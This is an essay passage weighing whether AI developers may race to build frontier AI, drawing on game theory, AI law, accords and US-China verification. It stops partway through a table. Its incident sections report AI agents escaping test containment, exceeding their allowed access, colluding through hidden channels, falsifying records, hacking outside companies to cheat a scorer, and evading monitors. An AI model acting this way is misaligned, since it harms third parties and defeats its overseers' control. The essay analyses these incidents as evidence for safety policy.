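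Alignment research directly addresses only one of the five dangers, that AI seizes power. If each danger had an independent 3% chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be about 14%, and solving alignment would reduce it only to about 11.5%. Much of the protection against the other four has to come from laws, treaties and institutions, which take time to build however good the technology is.

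One of the main reasons Anthropic gave in 2023 for working at the frontier was that safety researchers need advanced models to study. In their argument about alignment, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that such models help, but argue that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to learn from models at each level before stronger ones replace them. Tests for dangerous abilities also lose most of their value if competition prevents a developer from stopping when a model fails them.

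They then adjust the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma described in the first section. Because a race is so dangerous, each side gets 1 instead of 2 if both race. Because the winner may not gain lasting dominance, a side that races alone gets 3 instead of 4. If the rival holds back, racing is now no better than holding back, since both give 3. If the rival races, racing is still better, since it gives 1 instead of 0. On these numbers, a country that could not influence its rival would lose nothing by racing, so their case depends on the claim that holding back makes the rival less likely to race.

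The best objection is that they define racing as making speed the main aim, so their argument counts more against reckless speed than against building frontier AI at all. Much of it would not apply to a company that keeps up with its competitors while taking time for safety. Anthropic claims to do this, but it is unclear whether any company can when leads last only months.

The sum at the start of this section leaves out war, because war could happen before anyone wins. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, which Rendall wrote with the same two philosophers, argues that a race could make war more likely in several ways. Governments might give machines more control over weapons in order to react faster. They cannot count AI systems as they count missiles, so two governments could each think they were the stronger. A government might also fear that a rival's AI would soon find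 its nuclear submarines, and strike before that happened. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures would defeat such attempts to disarm a nuclear power, but a frightened government might strike before it knew whether they would. In the favourable version of the invented example, where racing cuts the total from 17.5% to 14%, an additional 4% chance of a catastrophic war would cancel the benefit.

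### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious known failure at a leading developer happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack. Groups of AI agents (copies of the models working on separate tasks) escaped the restrictions meant to isolate them and broke into the model-sharing website Hugging Face.

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the attack over six days at OpenAI's offices, without payment. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unapproved channel. About 700 of them joined the attack.

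The agents mostly wanted to cheat on their test. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and they hoped that data held by Hugging Face would help them fool the automated scorer. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their instructions, but joined because they thought it would help the group. Some sacrificed their own chance of passing to gather information for the others. About 7% of the transcripts examined contained records agents had falsified, though all the falsifications the investigators found were small trials. A few agents refused to take part.

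The agents took control of some of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They later gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports no effect on OpenAI's products or customer data, but accepts that the incident should never have happened and calls it a "warning shot".

None of this proves that competition caused the failure. OpenAI blamed training that had rewarded cheating, agents that kept working on impossible tasks, safeguards it had not applied to internal tests, and poor communication between its teams. A company with no competitors could make all these mistakes.

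The dates do suggest haste, however. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents using the internet without permission and leaving messages for one another. The agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI opened a security investigation the next day, but the people leading it did not know how significant the earlier signs were. By 8 July OpenAI had resumed the hacking tests, and the attack on Hugging Face began within days.

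OpenAI also had safeguards it could have used. It found afterwards that agents were over 100 times less likely to attack its infrastructure when tested with the instructions and software around the public version of ChatGPT. It also concluded that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be optimistic, since METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) described several ways an agent could have avoided the monitoring OpenAI had in July. But a developer willing to wait could have extended the monitoring to these tests before running them.

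After the attack, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its newest models intended for release, and its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold in late August. The company said its safety work had come at significant cost and delayed its research. This is the trade-off Armstrong and colleagues assumed, at least for this kind of safety.

### Other companies' incidents and risk assessments

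Anthropic's models, like OpenAI's, attacked real companies. Between late July and early September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during hacking tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

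CNN reported a similar case in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026), and The Indian Express reported another in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). METR has documented dozens of less publicised cases across the major AI companies in which agents clearly acted against their developers' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have some of the best safety grades in the industry, so having better safety practices than rivals evidently does not rule out this kind of failure.

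A developer's products can also help the people it wants to keep the technology from. Martin describes an Anthropic report that users in unnamed countries had tried to use Claude for research that could contribute to biological weapons. Anthropic's ability to detect such attempts is a point in favour of closed models like Claude. But those users would have had less to gain from trying if no capable model had been available.

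The companies' assessments of their newest models are mixed. OpenAI wrote in August that its models had reached a level that could allow a real loss of control. In November, Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Claude Mythos 5.2 as low. In tests with deliberately weakened restrictions, the model used files or credentials outside its permitted area in 3.1% of scenarios, against 39% for the earlier Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

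That large improvement in a few months supports the view that a leader can become safer while moving quickly. But models may behave better when they suspect they are being tested. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), AISI reported that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an alignment test. A low rating also doesn't show how much safer the model would have been if Anthropic had taken more time. Proportionality depends on that difference, which is much harder to estimate.

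### AI that speeds up AI research

Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) also found an acceleration in OpenAI's data, where models' error in predicting unseen text had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. The data do not show how much of this was due to AI doing research, and lower error does not translate directly into dangerous abilities.

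The acceleration in AI progress makes each month of haste more dangerous. Suppose researchers need six months to understand a failure like the one at OpenAI. At the early-2025 rate of progress, the newest models could do tasks 1.8 times as long by the end of that period. At the current rate, they could do tasks 3.2 times as long, so what the researchers learned may no longer apply to them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents that was no better behaved could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

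Acceleration also strengthens the argument for racing, because a small lead now could become a large one. AI can also speed up safety research. OpenAI's investigators used AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, which they could not have read themselves in the time they had. But those agents made errors that the investigators missed for a while, and often accepted the attackers' own view of events. The agents reading the transcripts were also copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. If AI speeds up model development more than it speeds up reliable checking, faster progress will keep raising the developer's own risk.

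### What the incidents do to the sum

Defenders of racing can point out that the damage was small and no catastrophe followed, but this is weak evidence that the risk was small. If seven such incidents each had an independent 5% chance of ending in catastrophe, there would still be about a 70% chance that none of them did. The harm also depended on what the models could do. If Amodei is right, a more capable group of agents with the same tendencies could have done far more damage.

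Another reply is that disclosure is evidence of care. OpenAI gave the investigators over a thousand unredacted transcripts and let them question nine researchers, and Wijk and colleagues called the exercise an excellent precedent. OpenAI also announced its involvement a day after its staff connected the agents to the break-in. But Hugging Face had already made the attack public, so keeping quiet would have been risky. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the investigators' report, and it kept the effectiveness of its safeguards and the extent of the breach out of their review. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, drew attention on the day the reports came out to what the company had still not disclosed. Openness after a failure is a good reason to trust a developer's account of it, and it helps others avoid the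 same mistake, but it doesn't make up for ignoring the signs in May.

One reply is that a less open rival might have had the same failures and hidden them. If so, the calculation should use a higher risk for the rival as well as for the developer. Adding the same amount to everyone's risk raises the total but leaves the comparison between racing and not racing unchanged. In the invented example, adding five points for every possible winner would give 22.5% without racing and 23% with it. The incidents count against racing only to the extent that haste caused them, or that they reveal a smaller difference in risk between the developer and its rival than people had believed. OpenAI's quick return to testing is some evidence of haste. The record of break-ins at four leading American companies makes the difference look smaller, unless their rivals are hiding worse failures.

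Nobody has shown that they are. Chinese developers publish much less about their safety tests, so outsiders could easily miss an incident, but secrecy alone is not evidence of one. Their best models were also weaker at hacking in July and may not have been capable of such an attack. OpenAI expected other models, including open ones, to reach comparable abilities soon, and within weeks Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came close to an earlier generation of leading American models. So it may have been fortunate that the failure happened first at a company that would publish an account of it. But other developers benefit from that account whether or not OpenAI rushes to build its next model, and they will have more time to act on it if it doesn't rush.

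## Whether regulation or agreement could do the same work

ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that Amodei, Altman and Musk all said in September 2026 that AI development needed to slow down. Each could have slowed his own company that week, but their proposals depended on other companies, and to some extent governments, joining in. Under the necessity premise, racing is justified only if no less dangerous means would protect people equally well. If a law or an agreement could slow everyone, the worse-hands argument would fail even if the rival were close, determined and careless. The law or agreement wouldn't have to be perfect, because racing also protects people imperfectly.

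### Why nobody wants to slow down first

A developer that builds only to keep AI from worse hands would rather have everyone hold back than win a race. The prisoner's dilemma from the first section reflects this preference if two of its payoffs are swapped, so that each side gets 4 if both hold back and a side that races alone gets 3. As before, each gets 2 if both race, and a side that holds back alone gets 0. Each side now does best by doing what the other does. Game theorists call this an assurance problem, because both sides would hold back if each were sure enough that the other would.

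If the rival holds back with probability p, holding back is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Holding back is better only if p is above two thirds. That threshold is harder to meet with more rivals. A developer that is 90% sure that each of four independent rivals will hold back is only about 66% sure that all four will, which is just below two thirds.

Laws and inspections both reduce how confident a developer must be that its rival will hold back (the probability p) before holding back is the better choice. If a law imposes a fine worth 1 point on anyone who races, racing is worth 1 + p, and holding back is better when p is above one third. If there is no fine, but inspectors would catch a cheating rival early enough for the developer to recover some ground, holding back alone is worth 1 instead of 0, and p must be above one half. With both the fine and the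 inspectors, holding back is worth 1 + 3p and racing is worth 1 + p, so holding back is better if there is any chance that the rival will do the same.

These numbers are invented. Real developers also want revenue, which makes winning alone more attractive, so penalties would have to be larger. A treaty without fines or inspectors can help only by raising p. It can define what counts as holding back, which two honest developers might otherwise disagree about, but it gives neither much reason to believe the other.

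### American law since 2023

In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They also had to report how they protected its weights and how it did in safety tests. The order gave the government no power to stop a model that did badly. Trump revoked it on his first day in office in January 2025.

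Trump's orders have required little of developers. In January 2025 he told agencies to remove barriers to American leadership in AI, and that December he told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In September 2026 he ordered agencies to replace the term "AI" with "Super Intelligence", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race* (U.S. federal government, 2025), applies mainly to government agencies, and the *White House National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is only a proposal.

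The federal government suspended a frontier model, Claude Fable 5, in June 2026, so racing is probably not the only way to restrain a careless American company. But case-by-case orders give companies little assurance that their competitors will be restrained, because they can't predict when the government will act.

States have passed more general laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies mainly to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and earn more than $500 million a year. They must publish a safety framework, report on new models before releasing them, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law also protects whistleblowers. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

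SB 53 also fines a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework. If a company wrote an unconditional pause into its framework, California could therefore enforce it. But the company chooses what to promise, and can weaken the framework later if it publishes the change and its reasons, so the law may encourage developers to promise less. The fines are also small for a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, which takes in $1 million about every ten minutes.

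New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and resembles California's law, but allows only 72 hours to report critical safety incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The bill legislators passed in June 2025 would also have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped that provision. In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which had a similar provision.

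Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, though the audits do not begin until 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Audits could help with the assurance problem by giving competitors a reason to believe a company's account of its own safety.

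The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would go much further. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced development. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) objected that the bill would cover systems that already exist. Congress has not passed it, and Casar now prioritizes a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

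### Europe and China

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act, which was still under negotiation in 2023, has required developers of general-purpose models to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk. Developers of such models must also test them, reduce the risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents.

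In August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. The postponements the Commission proposed in November 2025 mainly concern high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment, and do not change the main duties for general-purpose models.

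The act binds American and Chinese developers if they offer their models in Europe, so it could give each country some assurance about the other's developers without a treaty. But it doesn't cover models that companies in California or Beijing train and use internally without putting them on the European market. Some strong models also fall below the threshold, including Kimi K2.5 by Epoch AI's estimate. The Commission can designate a smaller model as a systemic risk, but it has to notice the model first.

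China finalised its first rules for generative AI in the summer of 2023. Companies whose public services could influence opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator, which can have a service suspended. Since September 2025, companies must also label AI-generated content, visibly and in the file's metadata. A national standard lists 31 risks to test for, mostly concerning political content, discrimination, commercial violations, individual rights and reliability.

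These rules give Beijing a strong power to stop public products, but they do little about catastrophic risk. Labelling synthetic video, for example, does not stop a model from helping someone make a pathogen. Like the April 2023 draft, the rules also exempt research that a company keeps to itself. The second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, discusses loss of control and weapons, but it is guidance, not law. Beijing could fairly easily extend its system to cover dangerous capabilities, because companies already have to register before launching a public service. It would have to make the existing assessment stricter, but it would not need a new institution.

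| Rule | Main duties for a frontier developer | Can it stop or delay a model? |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110, 2023 to 2025 | Report large training runs and safety tests | No |
| California's SB 53, from 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework, and report incidents | Only by enforcing the developer's own promises |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours | Not directly |
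| Illinois's SB 315, from 2027 | Undergo annual independent audits from 2028 | Not directly |
| EU AI Act, enforceable from 2026 | Test models, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents | Yes, on the European market |
| Chinese rules on generative AI, from 2023 | Pass a security assessment and register public services | Yes, for public services in China |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, not enacted | Stop building superintelligence and its listed precursors | Yes |

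### The White House accord and other pledges

On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, along with Brockman for OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (webindia123, 2026) quotes much of the text. Each company promises four layers of control. It will monitor its models during training and deployment for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking. An internal team will check that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator will check it again. An independent committee of the board will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

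The accord sets no threshold for how dangerous a model must be before its developer has to delay it. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the accord also has no enforcement mechanism. The signatories accept that the measures might later become law. But Trump opposes federal legislation, Congress is at an impasse, and the vice president would rather work with AI companies than regulate them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, The Straits Times reported in *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

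Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei called the accord only "a start". Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considered the accord a positive step that left other questions unanswered. If the companies keep their promises, the outside checks may catch some failures like those at OpenAI in May. But the accord does little to solve the assurance problem, because the audit reports go to each company's own board, and Anthropic may never learn of it if an auditor finds that Meta's monitoring doesn't work.

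Companies had already made a stronger promise in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024. Sixteen of them agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The signatories included Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and China's Zhipu (now Z.ai). On paper, this was a shared, conditional agreement to stop that included a Chinese developer. But each company set its own thresholds, nobody checked compliance, and Z.ai and Mistral never published the frameworks they had promised.

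The Paris Declaration of 9 November 2026 commits developers to mechanisms that can shut down their models, "including during training and internal use" (Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). Most laws don't cover that stage, but this commitment doesn't oblige developers to stop a model. The declaration also says that participants will publish their non-sensitive test results in a standard format, which would help competitors judge one another. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and nine governments signed it. Google, Meta, xAI and the American and Chinese governments did not, nor did any Chinese company.

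Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft have since signed the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles on a human-centred approach to AI (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, December). Each new pledge may make careless conduct a little more embarrassing, but none binds all the leading developers to anything one could enforce against another.

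### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China were among the 28 countries that, with the European Union, signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023. The declaration recognised that AI could cause catastrophic harm but imposed no duties. American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026 China's Commerce Ministry announced a "first dialogue" on AI between the two countries, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), but it was the first only under their trade consultations.

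During Xi's state visit later that week, the two governments agreed to hold further talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which match almost word for word except that the White House calls the technology "Super Intelligence". Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gives the same account. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Neither government promised to limit what its companies build.

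The incident channel could still prevent a disaster. If escaped agents like OpenAI's broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might mistake the break-in for an American attack, and a quick call could stop it from retaliating. But a warning after an accident would not show whether the other side is racing. As late as 17 November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

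Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted the November talks to also cover shared testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This would be a useful first step, because two countries that measure danger differently cannot agree on when a model is too dangerous.

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That is broader than the nuclear understanding of 2024, but "involved" could mean anything from choosing a target to pressing a button. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a wider agreement, but it binds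 nobody until the governments say what the guardrails are. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reported that the dispute over AI chips remained unresolved.

In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri proposed that the next talks between China and the United States take up a more demanding subject, what developers must do before releasing a system. Such rules would come closer to solving the assurance problem, since each country could enforce them on its own companies and watch what the other's companies released.

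### What each side could check

Amodei has described several possible agreements with China, in order of difficulty. ABC News reported that he thought a ban on narrow, obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the most feasible. Testing models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder. A "speed limit" on AI that improves itself would be harder still. The harder agreements would generally need more intrusive verification, although a ban on secret weapons work would be very difficult to check too. Such a ban may hold anyway, because neither government wants amateurs to have these weapons.

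Large training runs are the easiest thing to detect. Performing 10²⁶ operations in three months would take about 32,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of their peak speed. With cooling, they would draw roughly 45 megawatts, enough for more than 30,000 American homes. Satellites can spot the buildings and power equipment, and visiting inspectors could count the chips. Only a few factories make such chips, so governments could also compare the number made with the number declared.

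Smaller runs are much easier to hide. On the same assumptions, a run the size of Kimi K2.5's would take fewer than 2,000 chips for three months. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, a result that takes 32,000 chips today will take about 3,600 in two years. An agreement that limited the number of chips would have to keep lowering the limit, and inspectors would have more and more sites to watch.

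Knowing where the chips are doesn't show what they are being used for, because the same data centre can answer customers' questions, train a new model or run thousands of AI agents that do research. To enforce a speed limit, inspectors would probably have to examine records inside the companies or rely on tamper-proof monitoring built into the chips, which would still have to be developed and which both sides would have to trust. Anthropic has begun giving outside evaluators offices, badges and company laptops, and Altman has said that OpenAI will do the same. That works for evaluators whom a company trusts, but Beijing would suspect an American with the same access at DeepSeek of spying.

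Finished models are easier to check if their developers publish the weights, as most leading Chinese developers do. American evaluators tested Kimi K3 themselves, for example. But they can run such tests only after a model's release, when it is too late to prevent the release, and they learn nothing about models that a company uses only internally. No inspection could reliably find a stolen copy of the weights on a hidden drive or a better training method that a few engineers kept secret.

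Governments have dealt with similar limits before by banning only what they could detect. The test ban treaty of 1963 prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left underground tests legal, largely because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on inspections. An AI treaty could likewise start with the largest training runs. It would leave a lot of AI development uncontrolled, but it would slow the part of the race that depends on the most chips.

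### Do developers owe more support for rules?

A developer that says it would slow down if everyone did has a strong reason to want a law that makes everyone slow down. It can consistently support such a law while racing until the law takes effect, just as someone can favour a higher tax without paying extra voluntarily. But a developer that opposes every workable limit cannot cite the absence of limits as its reason for racing. Williams and Freund made a similar complaint when they urged Anthropic to campaign harder.

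Amodei has since asked for much stronger rules. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared AI with aircraft and called for mandatory outside testing in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Under his proposal, the government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. He said Anthropic had supported the laws in California, New York and Illinois, but transparency was no longer enough.

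Amodei's November outline for legislation goes further. Under its five principles, developers would have to assess risks, undergo tests and audits, and let outside evaluators work inside their companies. The law would also set speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and would pace development at the frontier. The speed limits and pacing address the assurance problem most directly, because they would slow both a company and its competitors. The outline is not binding, and although Anthropic has taken some steps towards following it voluntarily, he describes them as first steps that the company still has to formalise.

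Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to lock in its own dominance. The worry is reasonable, since a large company can afford tests that would ruin a small one. Thresholds based on revenue or computing power reduce the problem by exempting small companies. A power to block dangerous models would also apply first to the company with the most capable ones, which is often Anthropic.

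Other leading developers have been less specific. Altman welcomed a federal framework and said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation, or for an exemption from competition law, before acting on safety. Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped fund Leading the Future, a political group launched in 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. OpenAI may want shared limits because it cannot risk slowing down alone, but Brockman's funding was helping to make them less likely. Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group in 2026.

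Amodei has a reasonable defence of having asked for less in earlier years. He argues that nobody knew in 2023 or 2024 exactly what form the risks would take, so early rules might have imposed pointless work while missing the real dangers. But waiting for clear evidence is also risky. New York's law will take effect about 18 months after the legislature first passed it. At the recent rate measured by METR, the length of tasks that models can complete would grow 32-fold in that time. Rules that start only when a danger is obvious will usually arrive too late, so lawmakers need to give regulators powers they can adjust.

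Developers cannot pass laws, and Trump's opposition would be hard to overcome even if they all campaigned together. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only liability, regulation and a change in the race itself would reduce the risks, Duball reported. He may be right, but this Congress might still do nothing. Regulation could restrain American rivals, so in their case the necessity premise can be defended only as a prediction that politics will prevent it. The companies that rely on this prediction have some influence over whether it comes true.

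### If China refused or cheated

American law does not bind Beijing, so China is the strongest remaining argument for the necessity premise. Gao Wen and other senior Chinese advisers rejected calls to slow down in December. But in Shenzhen, Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi gave up nothing by making this appeal, and shared limits would benefit China because it is behind. Still, Americans cannot assume China would refuse global rules when their own president has rejected them.

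China has little reason to accept an agreement that keeps it permanently behind and leaves all the chip restrictions in place, nor does the US have much reason to lift those restrictions for a promise it cannot check. The two governments might trade some access to chips for inspections of the sites that use them, but neither has publicly offered such a deal.

China might also sign an agreement and break it. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention against biological weapons, which had no inspections, and secretly ran an enormous weapons programme for years. The 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles did have inspections, which helped it last for three decades. The US and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under it. The US withdrew in 2019 and accused Russia of cheating.

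The harm from a breach would depend on how soon the other side noticed. Suppose China is five months behind and both countries agree to develop AI at half their current speed, but China secretly continues at full speed. It would gain half a month on the US every month and catch up in ten months. If the US discovered the breach after three months, it would still lead by three and a half months. If China instead breached a complete halt, it would gain a full month every month. It would catch up in five months, and after three months the American lead would be two months. The danger is probably smaller in both cases, since China would have fewer new American models to learn from.

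Amodei's latest remarks fit this calculation. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026) reports that he would consider a temporary halt if other major countries joined, but doubts that it would last. He prefers national regulation, chip controls, limits on distillation and faster adoption of safeguards, which he hopes could provide the extra year or two he wants for safety research. He has also argued that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up "relatively little strategic advantage". Distrust of China is therefore a good reason to prefer a speed limit with inspections to a halt, but it doesn't justify rejecting both.

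## Whether a duty to slow down has been triggered

The United States and China have not agreed to limit the pace of frontier AI development, so for now each developer has to decide how fast it may go. Building frontier AI exposes billions of people to a danger they never accepted, which would ordinarily be wrong. If a developer's only justification is the threat of frontier AI in worse hands, it may do only what that threat requires, and less as the threat shrinks. Self-defence has the same limit, since a person under attack may use enough force to stop the attacker but must stop when the attacker gives up.

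If a premise of the "worse hands" argument fails, a developer is not automatically obliged to slow down, because it may have other reasons to build. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI does speed up medicine, more people will die if it is delayed. But that benefit has to outweigh the danger without counting the threat from rivals. If China turned out to be far behind, a developer would have to weigh the risks and benefits again before continuing at the same speed for the sake of medicine.

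### Why Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project

The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the American atomic bomb project at Los Alamos in early 1944 because he feared that Hitler would get the bomb first and thought that only an Allied bomb could deter him from using it. Late that year he learned that Germany had given up trying to build one, and in December he left. Almost all his colleagues stayed, and the reasons they gave him, good or bad, were different from his reason for joining. Some wanted to see whether the bomb would work, and others hoped it would save American lives in the war against Japan.

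The comparison with AI fails at the most important point, because Germany had no working bomb programme in 1944, while Chinese developers are active and only months behind. A developer could therefore accept Rotblat's reasoning and still decide to continue. But the German army had stopped aiming for a bomb in 1942, so the fear that drove Rotblat had been out of date for about two years. A developer that uses a threat to justify its work should keep checking that the threat still exists.

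### What a developer owes when a premise fails

Each of the six premises has its own consequence if it turns out to be false.

| What turns out to be true | What the developer should do |
|---|---|
| The worse actor is far behind (closeness fails) | Stop, or slow down for as long as the lead allows |
| The rival would hold back if the developer did (intent fails) | Hold back, and let the rival see it |
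| The rival is just as safe (comparison fails) | Match the rival's care, and stop treating its success as a disaster |
| A lead keeps the technology from nobody and limits no harm (efficacy fails) | Give up this reason for speed |
| Haste adds more danger than it averts (proportionality fails) | Slow down until it no longer does |
| A workable agreement is available (necessity fails) | Join it |

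Whether the argument for racing holds depends on the rival. Open-weight models follow the frontier within months, so developers have little reason to race against terrorists. Outside graders see little difference in safety between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so none of the three has much reason to race the other two. China remains close and its government is authoritarian, so the argument still holds there. That threat is enough to justify building, but only as fast as it requires.

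Keeping the American lead over China may not require much from any single company. Suppose Anthropic is two months ahead of OpenAI and seven months ahead of China. If Anthropic stopped work tomorrow and OpenAI carried on, the American lead would fall from seven months to five, so fear of China can justify only the two months that Anthropic adds. If OpenAI and Google then stopped for the same reason, the lead would disappear. The last company still working would therefore have a much better justification for continuing than the first company to stop did.

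A different reason Amodei gives for staying near the front is that a leading company can pull others towards safer practices. But he accepts that a company can also do this from behind, though less powerfully, and that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic encourages its competitors to race towards superintelligence as well as towards safety. He thinks the gain in safety doesn't justify the race to superintelligence, because he considers even Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate.

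### Four ways to slow down

Stopping means giving up development, as Joseph Rotblat did when he left the Manhattan Project. A pause is a halt with a date or condition for starting again. Pacing means slowing progress without halting it. Declining to accelerate means that a developer keeps its present pace but refuses new ways to go faster, such as letting its newest model do its research.

OpenAI did two of these in August 2026. On 7 August it paused parts of the development of its Astra model, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). X-Risk Daily reported on 21 August that OpenAI had said three days earlier, after the Hugging Face attack, that it would slow its overall pace while it overhauled its research and training systems.

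Withholding a finished model is different from all four. In August Anthropic said it had no plans to release a strong internal model that it calls Model 2, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Withholding Model 2 protects the public from its misuse, but Anthropic's researchers can still use it to build the next model. An analyst known as ChrisGPT told Axios that Anthropic would probably reach AGI first if other companies slowed down and it did not pause internally.

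Declining to accelerate is the least demanding of the four, because the developer gives up nothing it already has. Under the worse-hands argument, a developer could speed up only if the worse actor was speeding up or about to.

### How much room a seven-month lead gives

Suppose a developer is seven months ahead of its rival, measured in progress at full speed. If it drops to half speed while the rival continues at full speed, the rival gains half a month every month and catches up in 14 months. The developer makes seven months' progress in that time, so slowing down gives it seven extra months for safety work.

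Now suppose the rival depends partly on the developer's advances, so that it slows to three-quarters speed when the developer slows to half speed. The rival then gains only a quarter of a month on the developer each month, and the lead lasts 28 months. In that time, the developer makes progress that would have taken 14 months at full speed, so it gains 14 extra months.

| Developer's speed | Rival's speed | How long the lead lasts | Extra time for safety |
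|---|---|---|---|
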